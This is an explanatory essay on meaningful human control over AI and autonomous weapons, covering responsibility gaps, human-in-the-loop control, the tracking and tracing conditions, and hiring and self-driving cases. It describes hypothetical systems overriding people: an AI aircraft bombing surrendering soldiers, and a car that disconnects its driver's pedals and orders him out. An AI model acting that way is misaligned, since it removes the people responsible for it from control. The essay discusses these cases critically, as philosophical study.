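# Meaningful human control over AI, and the ability to refuse or limit a technology

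## What is meaningful human control, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over a machine that makes someone rightly answerable for what the machine does. The phrase comes from arms control. Richard Moyes, the head of the British disarmament organisation Article 36, introduced it in 2013 for attacks by autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medicine, hiring software and artificial intelligence (AI) in general.

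Almost every machine is under human control in the thin sense that somebody built it and switched it on. That is not enough to settle who should be held responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that policymakers still have to work out what more is needed.

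### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), compared that promise with a doctrine note that the Ministry of Defence had issued two years earlier. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system had properly assessed the rules of war. The minister's promise did not clearly rule out such an aircraft, because a human would still have set the limits of the mission, and that could be called human control.

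Article 36 thought it fell well short and asked for control over each individual attack, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and why a particular object has come up as a target. A human must start the attack by a positive action. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. On this account, control stops being meaningful when a weapon moves by itself from one attack to the next, even though each attack needs fresh thought.

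The paper also called for an international treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 published it while hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). So the phrase first appeared alongside two demands, one about how people conduct an attack and one about whether a kind of weapon should exist.

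Heather Roff, who began working with Moyes on the idea in 2014, recalled in *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), that he privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. This is one participant's memory, but it fits what happened, as many states that disliked the idea of a ban quickly took to the new phrase. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the phrase appealed to them because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it spared diplomats from having to define "autonomy".

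The same openness has drawn complaints ever since. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) points out that some people think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code has already exercised some of it. The United Nations expert group on these weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which keeps the underlying idea. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) attributes the change to a sense among some states that the older phrase had become too political.

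The phrase spread beyond the military because civilian systems raised the same problem. When a recruitment system steers a manager's choice of candidate, or a medical tool carries a bias into a diagnosis, it may be unclear who should answer for the result. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory for both weapons and cars. They proposed two conditions. A system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons (tracking), and what it does must be traceable to at least one human who understands it and accepts responsibility for it (tracing).

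### The responsibility gap

The worry behind meaningful human control is older than the phrase. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, then at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, named it the "responsibility gap". He starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she can control, which requires that she knows the relevant facts and can choose what to do based on them. With ordinary machines, responsibility is determined by the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do in normal use. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it does not, the manufacturer is.

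Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that keep learning during use upset this arrangement. Such a machine changes its own rules in response to what it encounters, so nobody can specify in advance what it will do in a given situation. Some of its errors are also unavoidable, because it learns by trial and error. When it causes harm, the operator did not choose the behaviour and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. The result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm because nobody had enough control or knowledge.

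The case people remember from the weapons debate comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In Sparrow (2007), *Killer Robots*, an aircraft directed by an AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI understood the situation and bombed them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would be tried for war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

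The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as a gunner accepts that shells may go astray. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the choice. Sparrow argues that punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moves people as human suffering does, and he sees no prospect of that for the foreseeable future. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame.

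How much this proves depends on how independent the machine is assumed to be. Sparrow assumes a weapon with something like motives of its own, and he concedes that the weapons that existed when he wrote were closer to artillery. Matthias assumes only that nobody can predict the particular error. A fairly obvious reply to both is that people who cannot predict a machine still control the decision to use it. Matthias concedes a little of this in a footnote, where he says that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might be answerable for selling it without proper warning of the dangers.

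The two philosophers give similar diagnoses but disagree about whether people can actually refuse the machines. Matthias writes that society must either stop using such machines or face the gap, and he dismisses the first course as "not a realistic option". Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons.

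### In, on and off the loop

Meaningful human control was supposed to keep the gap from opening, and keeping a person involved seems the simplest way to do that. Military writers describe how involved the person is by reference to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can override it. With a human off the loop, nobody can approve or override the system's actions once it is launched. British crews of the armed Reaper drone were in the loop because the weapons depended on their commands. Operators are on the loop when they supervise defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, ready to switch them off. At least 30 countries had such systems by 2015.

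These terms describe a person's position in the process, but not what she knows or can do there. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate the difference with an example adapted from earlier writers. A person sits in a room with instructions to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. She is fully in the loop, because the weapon never fires without her. But she doesn't know what the light means or whom the weapon will hit, so she has no basis for holding back. Article 36 (2015) made the same point more briefly to British members of parliament, saying that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer signals.

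Horowitz and Scharre use a second case to argue that machinery between a person and the target does not by itself remove control. A fighter pilot fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot knows about it only through sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and relies on another computer to steer the missile after launch. They still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the readings with an understanding of the weapon and the situation and judges whether this shot is lawful. From such cases they draw three components of meaningful control: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and designers and trainers have prepared both the weapon and the people for effective control.

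The disagreement is over what counts as "enough." In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of campaigning experts, asked for full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre answer that no army has had full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. This is a good objection to the committee's wording, but it assumes that what armies already do is an acceptable minimum. Roff and Moyes list that assumption among the matters still open for negotiation.

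Real operators can become like the person with the button without anyone intending it. Sparrow describes cockpit software that sorts incoming data and shows the pilot icons for friend, foe and level of threat. The pilot makes the final decision, but much of the judgement has already taken place inside the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person may have real causal influence but lack the psychological capacity to respond in the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do. Control can fail in a similar way when a person is on the loop, as in Holland Michel's example of a kill switch that nobody ever touches.

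One also cannot always count on having a human there. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells, intended for rural areas that lack an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, since a place with such an expert would not need the program. In war, Sparrow expects combat to become too fast for human decisions and enemies to attack the radio links that supervision depends on. He expects the first country to remove its operators to put pressure on the others to follow.

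Roff finds the idea of the loop altogether unhelpful. Human control, as she and Moyes meant it, consists of processes and rules that people make and enforce, and no one has ever had complete physical control of a weapon after releasing it. Wood goes further, arguing that even an off-the-loop weapon can be under meaningful control if its users limit it properly beforehand. Whether or not Wood is right, both consider more than the moment of firing, which raises the question of what exactly people are supposed to control.

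### Three things to control

By 2014, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had noticed that speakers were dropping "over individual attacks", the second half of Article 36's phrase. Some then meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over certain functions of a weapon, and UNIDIR urged them to say which. The same advice applies to AI in general, as a road accident shows.

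In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system did not brake in time and the human operator did not intervene. According to Abbink and colleagues, the court case ended with only the operator liable. But the American transport safety board also named Uber's poor safety culture as a key cause, and Abbink and colleagues think the Arizona regulator arguably bears some responsibility too. The operator, the company and the regulator had control over different things.

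The operator could control a single action of the system, whether the car braked. The equivalent is one attack for a weapon, or one applicant's rejection for a hiring tool. Most discussion of keeping a human "in the loop" is about control over single actions like these.

The company controlled the system throughout its life. It decided how engineers would design and test the system, how operators would supervise it, when it was ready for the road and what to change after a fault. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* argues for this wider view of control with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. Public discussion focuses on the operator, although developers had shaped the weapon and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. Roff and Moyes likewise want control before, during and after the use of force.

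The regulator made a different kind of decision, about whether experimental self-driving cars should be on public roads at all, and if so, within what limits. Abbink and colleagues treat such decisions as part of a society's control over the direction of its technology, which they recognise as a separate ideal within meaningful human control, alongside the responsibility of individuals. Suchman (2025), in *l/legal War*, similarly extends the discussion from military operations to democratic governance. A hospital, a town or a single person may also have to decide whether to use a technology.

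Forgoing a technology means not building it, not adopting it, or no longer using it, as a treaty banning all autonomous weapons would require. Biologists did this temporarily in the 1970s, when they halted research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) because they feared its consequences. Constraining a technology means allowing it only within limits on its purpose, scale, place or capability, as a law would if it permitted autonomous weapons only against incoming missiles. An officer who confines one attack to a small area is controlling a single action, and a company that replaces a faulty driving program with a better one is controlling a system over its life, but neither has decided whether such machines should exist.

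These three kinds of control don't always occur together. Suppose Matthias's cancer program has improved so much that local doctors understand each diagnosis and can overrule it, and its engineers test it, correct it and take responsibility for its errors. Suppose also that the region stopped training pathologists twenty years ago because the program did their work, and now can't manage without it. One view is that nothing is missing, since someone can fairly be held responsible for every diagnosis, which is what meaningful human control was meant to secure. Another is that people who can correct a system but can't do without it have lost an important kind of control, over whether to have the system at all. Can the first two kinds of control be complete while the third is missing?

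## What do the tracking and tracing conditions require?

Whether people can fully control a system they can no longer do without depends on what that control consists of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for it. They adapted both from the philosophy of free will, where the puzzle is how a person can control actions that her genes, upbringing and circumstances helped cause.

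Some philosophers think responsible people have a special power to escape the ordinary causes of action. If so, handing a decision to a machine, which lacks that power, seems to end human responsibility for it. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an action with ordinary causes, as long as she has rational control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory because it allows a person to remain responsible for a decision made through a machine. They do not defend the theory against its rivals, so anyone who rejects compatibilism will need another reason to accept their conditions.

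### Guidance control

The theory comes from a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads her to act, such as thinking the matter over, is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish this from regulative control, a stronger kind that includes the power to have acted otherwise.

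In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) break the definition of "moderately reasons-responsive" into two parts. One part, regular receptivity, requires that the person would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently in a range of possible situations with the same mechanism at work, and that these situations form an understandable pattern. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. If she would have recognised $5 million as too much, she is receptive to at least one reason against buying. But if she would have seen nothing wrong with $6 million, and can't explain why, her pattern of recognition makes no sense and it is doubtful that she is responsible for the purchase.

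The other part is weak reactivity, which requires at least one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason. One is enough, according to Fischer and Ravizza, because a mechanism that can react to any reason can react to all of them. Their first approximation of the theory was more lenient and required only a weakly responsive mechanism, as they explain in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012), the online edition of a chapter from their book.

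A person can have receptivity without reactivity. An agoraphobic may see from her window that somebody in the street needs help, and know that she ought to go, but be unable to leave the house. These tests use imagined situations only to learn what the actual mechanism is like. Similarly, we call a glass fragile because it would break if it fell, even if nobody is in a position to drop it.

The mechanism must also be the person's own, which means that she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for those effects, and she has evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random mechanism and can't shift responsibility to the coin. A brainwashed person, by contrast, may respond to reasons quite well but has grounds for denying that the mechanism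 is hers.

Todd and Tognazzini argue that a person can meet all these requirements and still not deserve blame. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises that pain is a reason not to slap Jessica or anybody else, but inexplicably cannot recognise your pain as a reason not to slap you. His mechanism responds to reasons in almost every other case, so he has guidance control over the slap. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such a pattern is not understandable. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows why he shouldn't. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory must at least require that a person be able to recognise the reason that is actually present.

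A machine like Tony is easy to imagine. Suppose that a self-driving car brakes for every pedestrian except people in wheelchairs. Its overall record might be excellent, but it would still fail to respond to the reason to brake whenever someone in a wheelchair crossed the road. Anyone who extends guidance control to machines has to say whether a good overall record is enough.

### From one mind to people and machines

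Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that many philosophers and cognitive scientists now think the mind extends into a person's body and surroundings. If so, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people act. The mechanism behind an air strike would include the commander, the operators, their screens and the weapon's software. One can then ask whether this whole mechanism responds to reasons, and whether it is anyone's own.

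The machine itself needs no moral understanding, because the arrangement as a whole has to respond properly, and other parts can make up for what the machine lacks. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road with a separate lane for them.

The extension creates a difficulty that the original theory did not have. Within one mind, the person whose reasons guide the action also owns the mechanism. When a mechanism includes many people, a system might respond to the reasons of lawmakers while an operator takes the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore split guidance control into two conditions that different people may satisfy. Reasons-responsiveness becomes tracking, and ownership becomes tracing.

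### Tracking: following the facts and the reasons

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, published in 1981. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. For example, you might be watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. You leave to make coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off the television, sure that he has won. In fact, rain stopped play while you were away, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know who had won.

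Nozick proposed that a person knows something, call it *p*, when four conditions hold:

1. *p* is true.
2. She believes *p*.
3. If *p* were false, she would not believe it.
4. If *p* were true, she would believe it.

Your belief about the match fails the third condition. If Federer had lost, the old broadcast would have fooled you just the same.

The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which describe what would happen if things were different. They are stronger than the "if–then" of elementary logic, which is true whenever the "if" part is false. On a day without a fire, for example, "if there is a fire, the broken smoke alarm will ring" is true in elementary logic. The subjunctive version, "if there were a fire, the broken smoke alarm would ring", is false because the alarm would stay silent.

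Two limits keep the test reasonable. First, *Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann, 2008) notes that the conditionals cover only close possible worlds, meaning situations fairly similar to the actual one, so it doesn't matter how the alarm would behave at the bottom of the sea. Second, *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the method of forming the belief is held fixed. For a machine, this means asking what the same sensors and software would report if the facts changed.

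Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the test to a military system that reports whether children are present at a target. The system passes if it would report children if, and only if, they were there. The two authors allow a system that works with probabilities to pass without being perfect, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

The result also depends on what the machine's users know. The same authors describe a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank contains. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

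According to Wolff (1998), critics object that Nozick's theory in *Philosophical Explanations* allows a person to know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *q*. Imagine a weapon that reports, "There is a truck on the road and it has no children in it." Children rarely travel on this road, so if the report were false, the most likely reason would be that there was no truck, which the sensors would detect. The weapon therefore passes the test for the whole report even though its sensors cannot detect who is inside the truck. Anyone who uses Nozick's conditionals to check a system should test each morally important fact separately.

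Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to follow the relevant human moral reasons as well as the facts, and to act on those reasons, because a weapon could detect children perfectly and still fire. If the figures at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would have to change with them. The system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the final effect.

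*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates tracking with someone who accepts a new job whenever the salary is higher, and for no other reason. That person's decisions track money, not how interesting the work is. An observer could discover this only by varying salary and interest separately.

The wording of the tracking condition partly addresses Tony's case. A car that ignores wheelchairs fails to respond to a reason that is relevant in the circumstances, even if it performs well on average. But when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the condition into advice for designers, they ask for tracking "in a sufficient number of occasions", which a car could achieve by performing well on average. The stricter wording seems better when a failure is predictable and always affects the same people.

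### The wolf, the husky and the snow

Their main illustration is a program that sorts photographs into wolves and huskies. It succeeds by looking for snow in the background, because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. To track wolves, the program would have to do three things: say "wolf" when shown an actual wolf, say "wolf" if it were shown a wolf in any of a wide range of settings, and not say "wolf" if it were shown a husky in any of those settings.

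The program meets the first requirement because it calls a wolf in snow a wolf. It fails the second because it would call a husky in snow a wolf, and the third because it would call a wolf on grass a husky. It would still make no mistakes on test pictures in which every wolf stands in snow and no husky does.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice the flaw. They chose 20 training pictures, all the wolves with snow and all the huskies without, and confirmed on 60 more that the predictions followed the snow or a light background. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the flaw as if someone had found it by accident in a working classifier.

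Their subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Each saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students said they trusted the program to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the same pictures with an explanation of what had driven each prediction. This time only three students trusted the program, and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small, and the same people answered twice, so the repeated questions may have prompted some of them to look harder. Still, more than a third of these technically trained students had initially trusted the classifier after seeing two errors that hinted at its reliance on snow.

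In a less artificial experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a widely used collection of online posts. Author names and message headers in that collection happened to reveal the subject, so they trained a second version after removing many such clues. On test messages from the same collection, the original program scored 94.0 per cent and the cleaned one 88.6. On web pages about the two subjects from elsewhere, the original fell to 57.3 per cent, not much better than guessing, while the cleaned one scored 69.0. Anyone choosing between them by the first test, which is the usual one, would have picked the program that was worse at tracking the subject matter.

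The words "demonstrably and verifiably" in the tracking condition matter partly because a good score shows only that a system's answers have matched the facts so far. To show that they would have matched if the facts had been different, one has to change the facts or look at how the system reaches its answers.

### Whose reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons, but not necessarily those of the person operating it. The reasons may belong to designers, programmers or lawmakers. For instance, a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules that a public authority has made, and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but not its owner's private view of what those rules mean. If the car refuses to speed when its owner is late, that refusal may therefore be what puts it under meaningful human control.

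The tracking condition is partly a moral one, because someone has to decide which reasons are relevant before anyone can test whether a system tracks them. People who accept the condition can disagree about which reasons those are.

### Tracing: someone who understands and will answer for it

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at the time. We still hold him responsible because we can trace the crash back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, tracing would clear him and place responsibility on that person.

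In the usual examples, tracing connects two moments in one person's life. Autonomous systems complicate this because many people contribute to what the system does, and a machine carries out part of the process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system, which can swerve away from another aircraft within a fraction of a second. Pilots normally defer to the system in an emergency, but they may override it in some situations, such as when the other pilot is plainly overriding his own system.

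Suppose the pilot needs to override the system to avoid the collision but can't. According to van den Hoven, whether he is responsible depends on what he did before the flight. A pilot has a duty to check, or have someone else check, whether the systems around him will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, his responsibility for the collision traces back to that failure, much as the drunk driver's traces back to the first drink.

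No pilot can inspect everything himself. He relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them failed to do the work properly, responsibility may be traced to that person instead of the pilot. Because users have a duty to check what a system will let them do, designers must not make it so opaque that users have no practical way of finding out.

A duty to check something before relying on it makes most sense if a person can act on a bad result. A pilot who discovers the fault on the ground can refuse to take off. If he had to fly whatever he found, he could learn of the danger by checking but could not avoid it, and it would be much harder to blame him for skipping the check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss this, but their example seems to depend on the pilot being free to stay on the ground.

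The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects it may have. The second is that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. Without such a person, the system resembles someone who has been brainwashed. It may respond well to reasons, but nobody can recognise its behaviour as their own.

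The phrase "in a position to understand" stops people from escaping responsibility by refusing to learn how a system works. But taken literally, it also allows a system to count as under control when many people could have understood it and none did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven surely want more than this, since they add that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not just to identify a culprit afterwards. They also doubt that an official duty to understand is enough. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon would have to judge its accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering, the training of its operators and several other things, and they think many commanders could not do this without better training.

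Some engineers have tried to measure how well a system meets the condition. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method for automated driving that divides the system into the driver, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, and scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Calvert also restates tracing as requiring the presence of people who can exert control and bear moral responsibility. This is stricter than the original condition, which requires understanding but does not explicitly mention power. Such scores could help a carmaker compare two designs, but they do not establish what score is high enough.

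### Bad ends and good intentions

A system under meaningful human control may still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say this weapon satisfies both conditions. Its behavior follows her intentions and reasons, and she understands it well enough to be fully to blame.

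This result is right if the purpose of control is to make someone answerable, since this commander clearly is. It is harder to reconcile with the wording of the tracking condition, which refers to the *relevant moral* reasons. If those are the reasons that ought to guide an attack, the weapon does not respond to them, and if they are whatever reasons the commander has, calling them moral adds little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of "the (wrong) relevant moral reasons", which reflects this tension but does not resolve it.

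Well-meaning people, on the other hand, can lack control. In another of their cases, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Tracing requires both understanding and acceptance of responsibility, and no single person here has both, so there is a responsibility gap. An organisation therefore cannot meet the tracing condition by giving the technical knowledge to one department and the accountability to another.

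### Four properties to design for

An engineer who wants to satisfy the two conditions still has to work out what to build. To help with this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, thirteen researchers at Delft University of Technology including van den Hoven, proposed four properties that a system should have. They brainstormed ways of meeting the conditions and grouped the results, so the properties rest on the judgement of people from several disciplines, not on trials of working systems.

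One of their two illustrations is a company that uses AI to choose among job applicants. Applicants record video answers to set questions. Software scores their suitability from their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice, which it links to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The company has trained the software on interviews with current employees and on their annual evaluations. The company sets a pass mark, and the software lists who goes on to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the company receive an explanation. The company likes the system because it is cheaper than hiring more screeners, and hopes that it will discriminate less and make the workforce more diverse.

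Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the roads, traffic and weather in which an automated car can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify an **explicit moral domain** as well, stating where a system *ought* to work and which moral reasons apply there, and then to keep the system within those limits. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. In the hiring case, the employer's reasons include reducing discrimination, while applicants have an interest in deciding how to present themselves. Writing these reasons down would make it awkwardly clear that the software has learned what went with good evaluations among people the company had already hired. Like the snow behind the wolves, a certain way of smiling might be common among successful employees without making them good at the job.

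The people and the AI need compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and who is doing what. It is dangerous, for example, if a driver believes that the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge. In hiring, the meaning of "competence" is crucial. If employers, applicants and software use different definitions of teamwork or creativity, the software may apply its own measure faithfully and still fail to follow the employer's reasons.

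**Ability and authority to match responsibility.** A person's responsibility should not exceed her authority over the system, and her authority should not exceed her ability to exercise it. The employer in the example has plenty of authority, since it sets the pass mark and decides whom to hire. But a manager who signs the software's list without assessing anyone herself lacks the ability to correct it. She would also have no control if the scores reached her only after the selection was over. The applicants are worse off because they cannot respond to a score.

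**Links between human decisions and the system's actions** must run in both directions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and it should be easy to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a record of all such decisions, and they acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. A rejected applicant's result might depend on the pass mark, the choice of current employees as a model, or a programmer's decision to count tone of voice. Without an explanation of the score, neither the applicant nor the employer can tell which.

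The hiring system does poorly by this standard, even though a human sets its pass mark and makes the final appointments. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. Having all four doesn't guarantee such control, and because each is a matter of degree, designers have to judge how much is enough in each setting.

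The employer could make a good deal of progress by retraining the software on better evidence of competence, giving managers the time and information to overrule it, and explaining every score. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that people should be able to decide that an AI system is unacceptable in certain contexts, so the employer should be free to drop the software if the improvements fail. But none of the four properties requires the employer to keep enough screening staff to fill its vacancies without the software.

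## Whose reasons should a system follow, and who answers for it?

An employer, a job applicant and a lawmaker may each have good reasons for wanting hiring software to behave in different ways. The tracking condition requires the software to follow the relevant reasons, and the tracing condition requires somebody to answer for it, but neither specifies which reasons are relevant or who should answer. Philosophers who accept the general approach have tried to fill in these details but disagree about most of them.

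### Near and distant reasons

In 2016 a Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. The car's sensors had not recognised the lorry. Autopilot was a partial system, so the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had performed within its known limits and that the driver had not supervised it properly despite several warnings.

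In one sense the driver was in control, because the car would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, argue that this was not enough, because the car did not respond to his intention to arrive safely. It failed to detect the lorry, and before that it failed to detect that the driver could no longer be relied on to step in. A better design might have slowed the car and stopped it in the emergency lane once he ignored the warnings.

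The intention to brake now is a proximal reason, and the plan to arrive safely is a distal one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take this distinction from the philosophy of action, where Michael Bratman and others studied how larger plans organise smaller intentions. A driver may make the same right turn to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and to do her job well the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank such reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. Distal reasons tend to be more complex and to work through proximal ones. Laws and social norms, which express the reasons of governments and whole societies, are at the distal end of the scale. The scale depends on the order of the reasons and not on time, so the intention of someone on Earth to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater is still proximal, even though the vehicle may take 14 minutes to turn.

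An older model from traffic psychology divides driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring and operating the controls. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this model makes control too easy to achieve, since a person who only chooses the destination could count as in control of a car she doesn't understand. Their own account implies that more automation can increase human control. If the Tesla had been better at detecting lorries and inattentive drivers, it would have required less of its driver and followed his plan more closely.

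They illustrate the idea with two rules for an imaginary car:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Lucy, who dislikes autopilots, drives this car home through thick fog. The car follows her steering until she is about to hit a wreck she can't see, then swerves around it, because driving straight on would defeat her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he presses the accelerator. The car disconnects the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue is a more distal reason than his plan to go home.

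Lucy would presumably be grateful. John's case is more troubling, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily advocating such cars. Other rules could give more weight to the driver's freedom.

The rules also have a problem that the two stories don't show. Suppose a driver who is late for a meeting brakes for a child. Braking conflicts with her plan to be on time, and the plan is more distal than the intention to brake, so under the first rule the car should ignore the brake. Applying the rules from the most distal reasons down can fix this, because the value of the child's life then rules out the plan before the plan can rule out braking. But the outcome then depends on which values and laws the designers treat as most distal, and a reason's distance from an action doesn't show how much the reason matters.

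### Good reasons and the user's reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count intentions, plans, values and norms as reasons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that none of these is, strictly speaking, a reason. Veluwenkamp adds that designers need to know exactly what a system should follow, because a person's plans can conflict with the reasons she has.

He distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. For example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day is going to be dry, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Both kinds can be proximal or distal, so placing a driver's intentions on that scale doesn't show whether any of them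 are good.

Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons. He draws on the theory of responsibility that the tracking condition came from. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons all the time, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. We say she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If acting on motivating reasons were enough for control, she would have full control.

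This reading helps explain the case of a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon follows her motivating reasons but not the normative ones, so it fails the tracking condition. She is still plainly to blame, which suggests that whether a system tracks the right reasons is a separate question from whether someone answers for it.

Veluwenkamp reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a woman has a reason to visit her mother simply because it is *her* mother, the reason is agent-relative, since it applies to her and not to her neighbour. If the reason is only that the visit would create happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anyone else who could create that happiness has the same reason. Classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

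Some defenders of the tracking condition hope to find the responsible person by asking whose reasons the system follows. If utilitarians are right, this can't work, because a reason for the car to slow down is agent-neutral, meaning that it belongs equally to the passenger and the designer. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. One could reject agent-neutral reasons, but many moral theories depend on them. One could return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, but would then lose the support of the theory of responsibility. Or one could use the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible.

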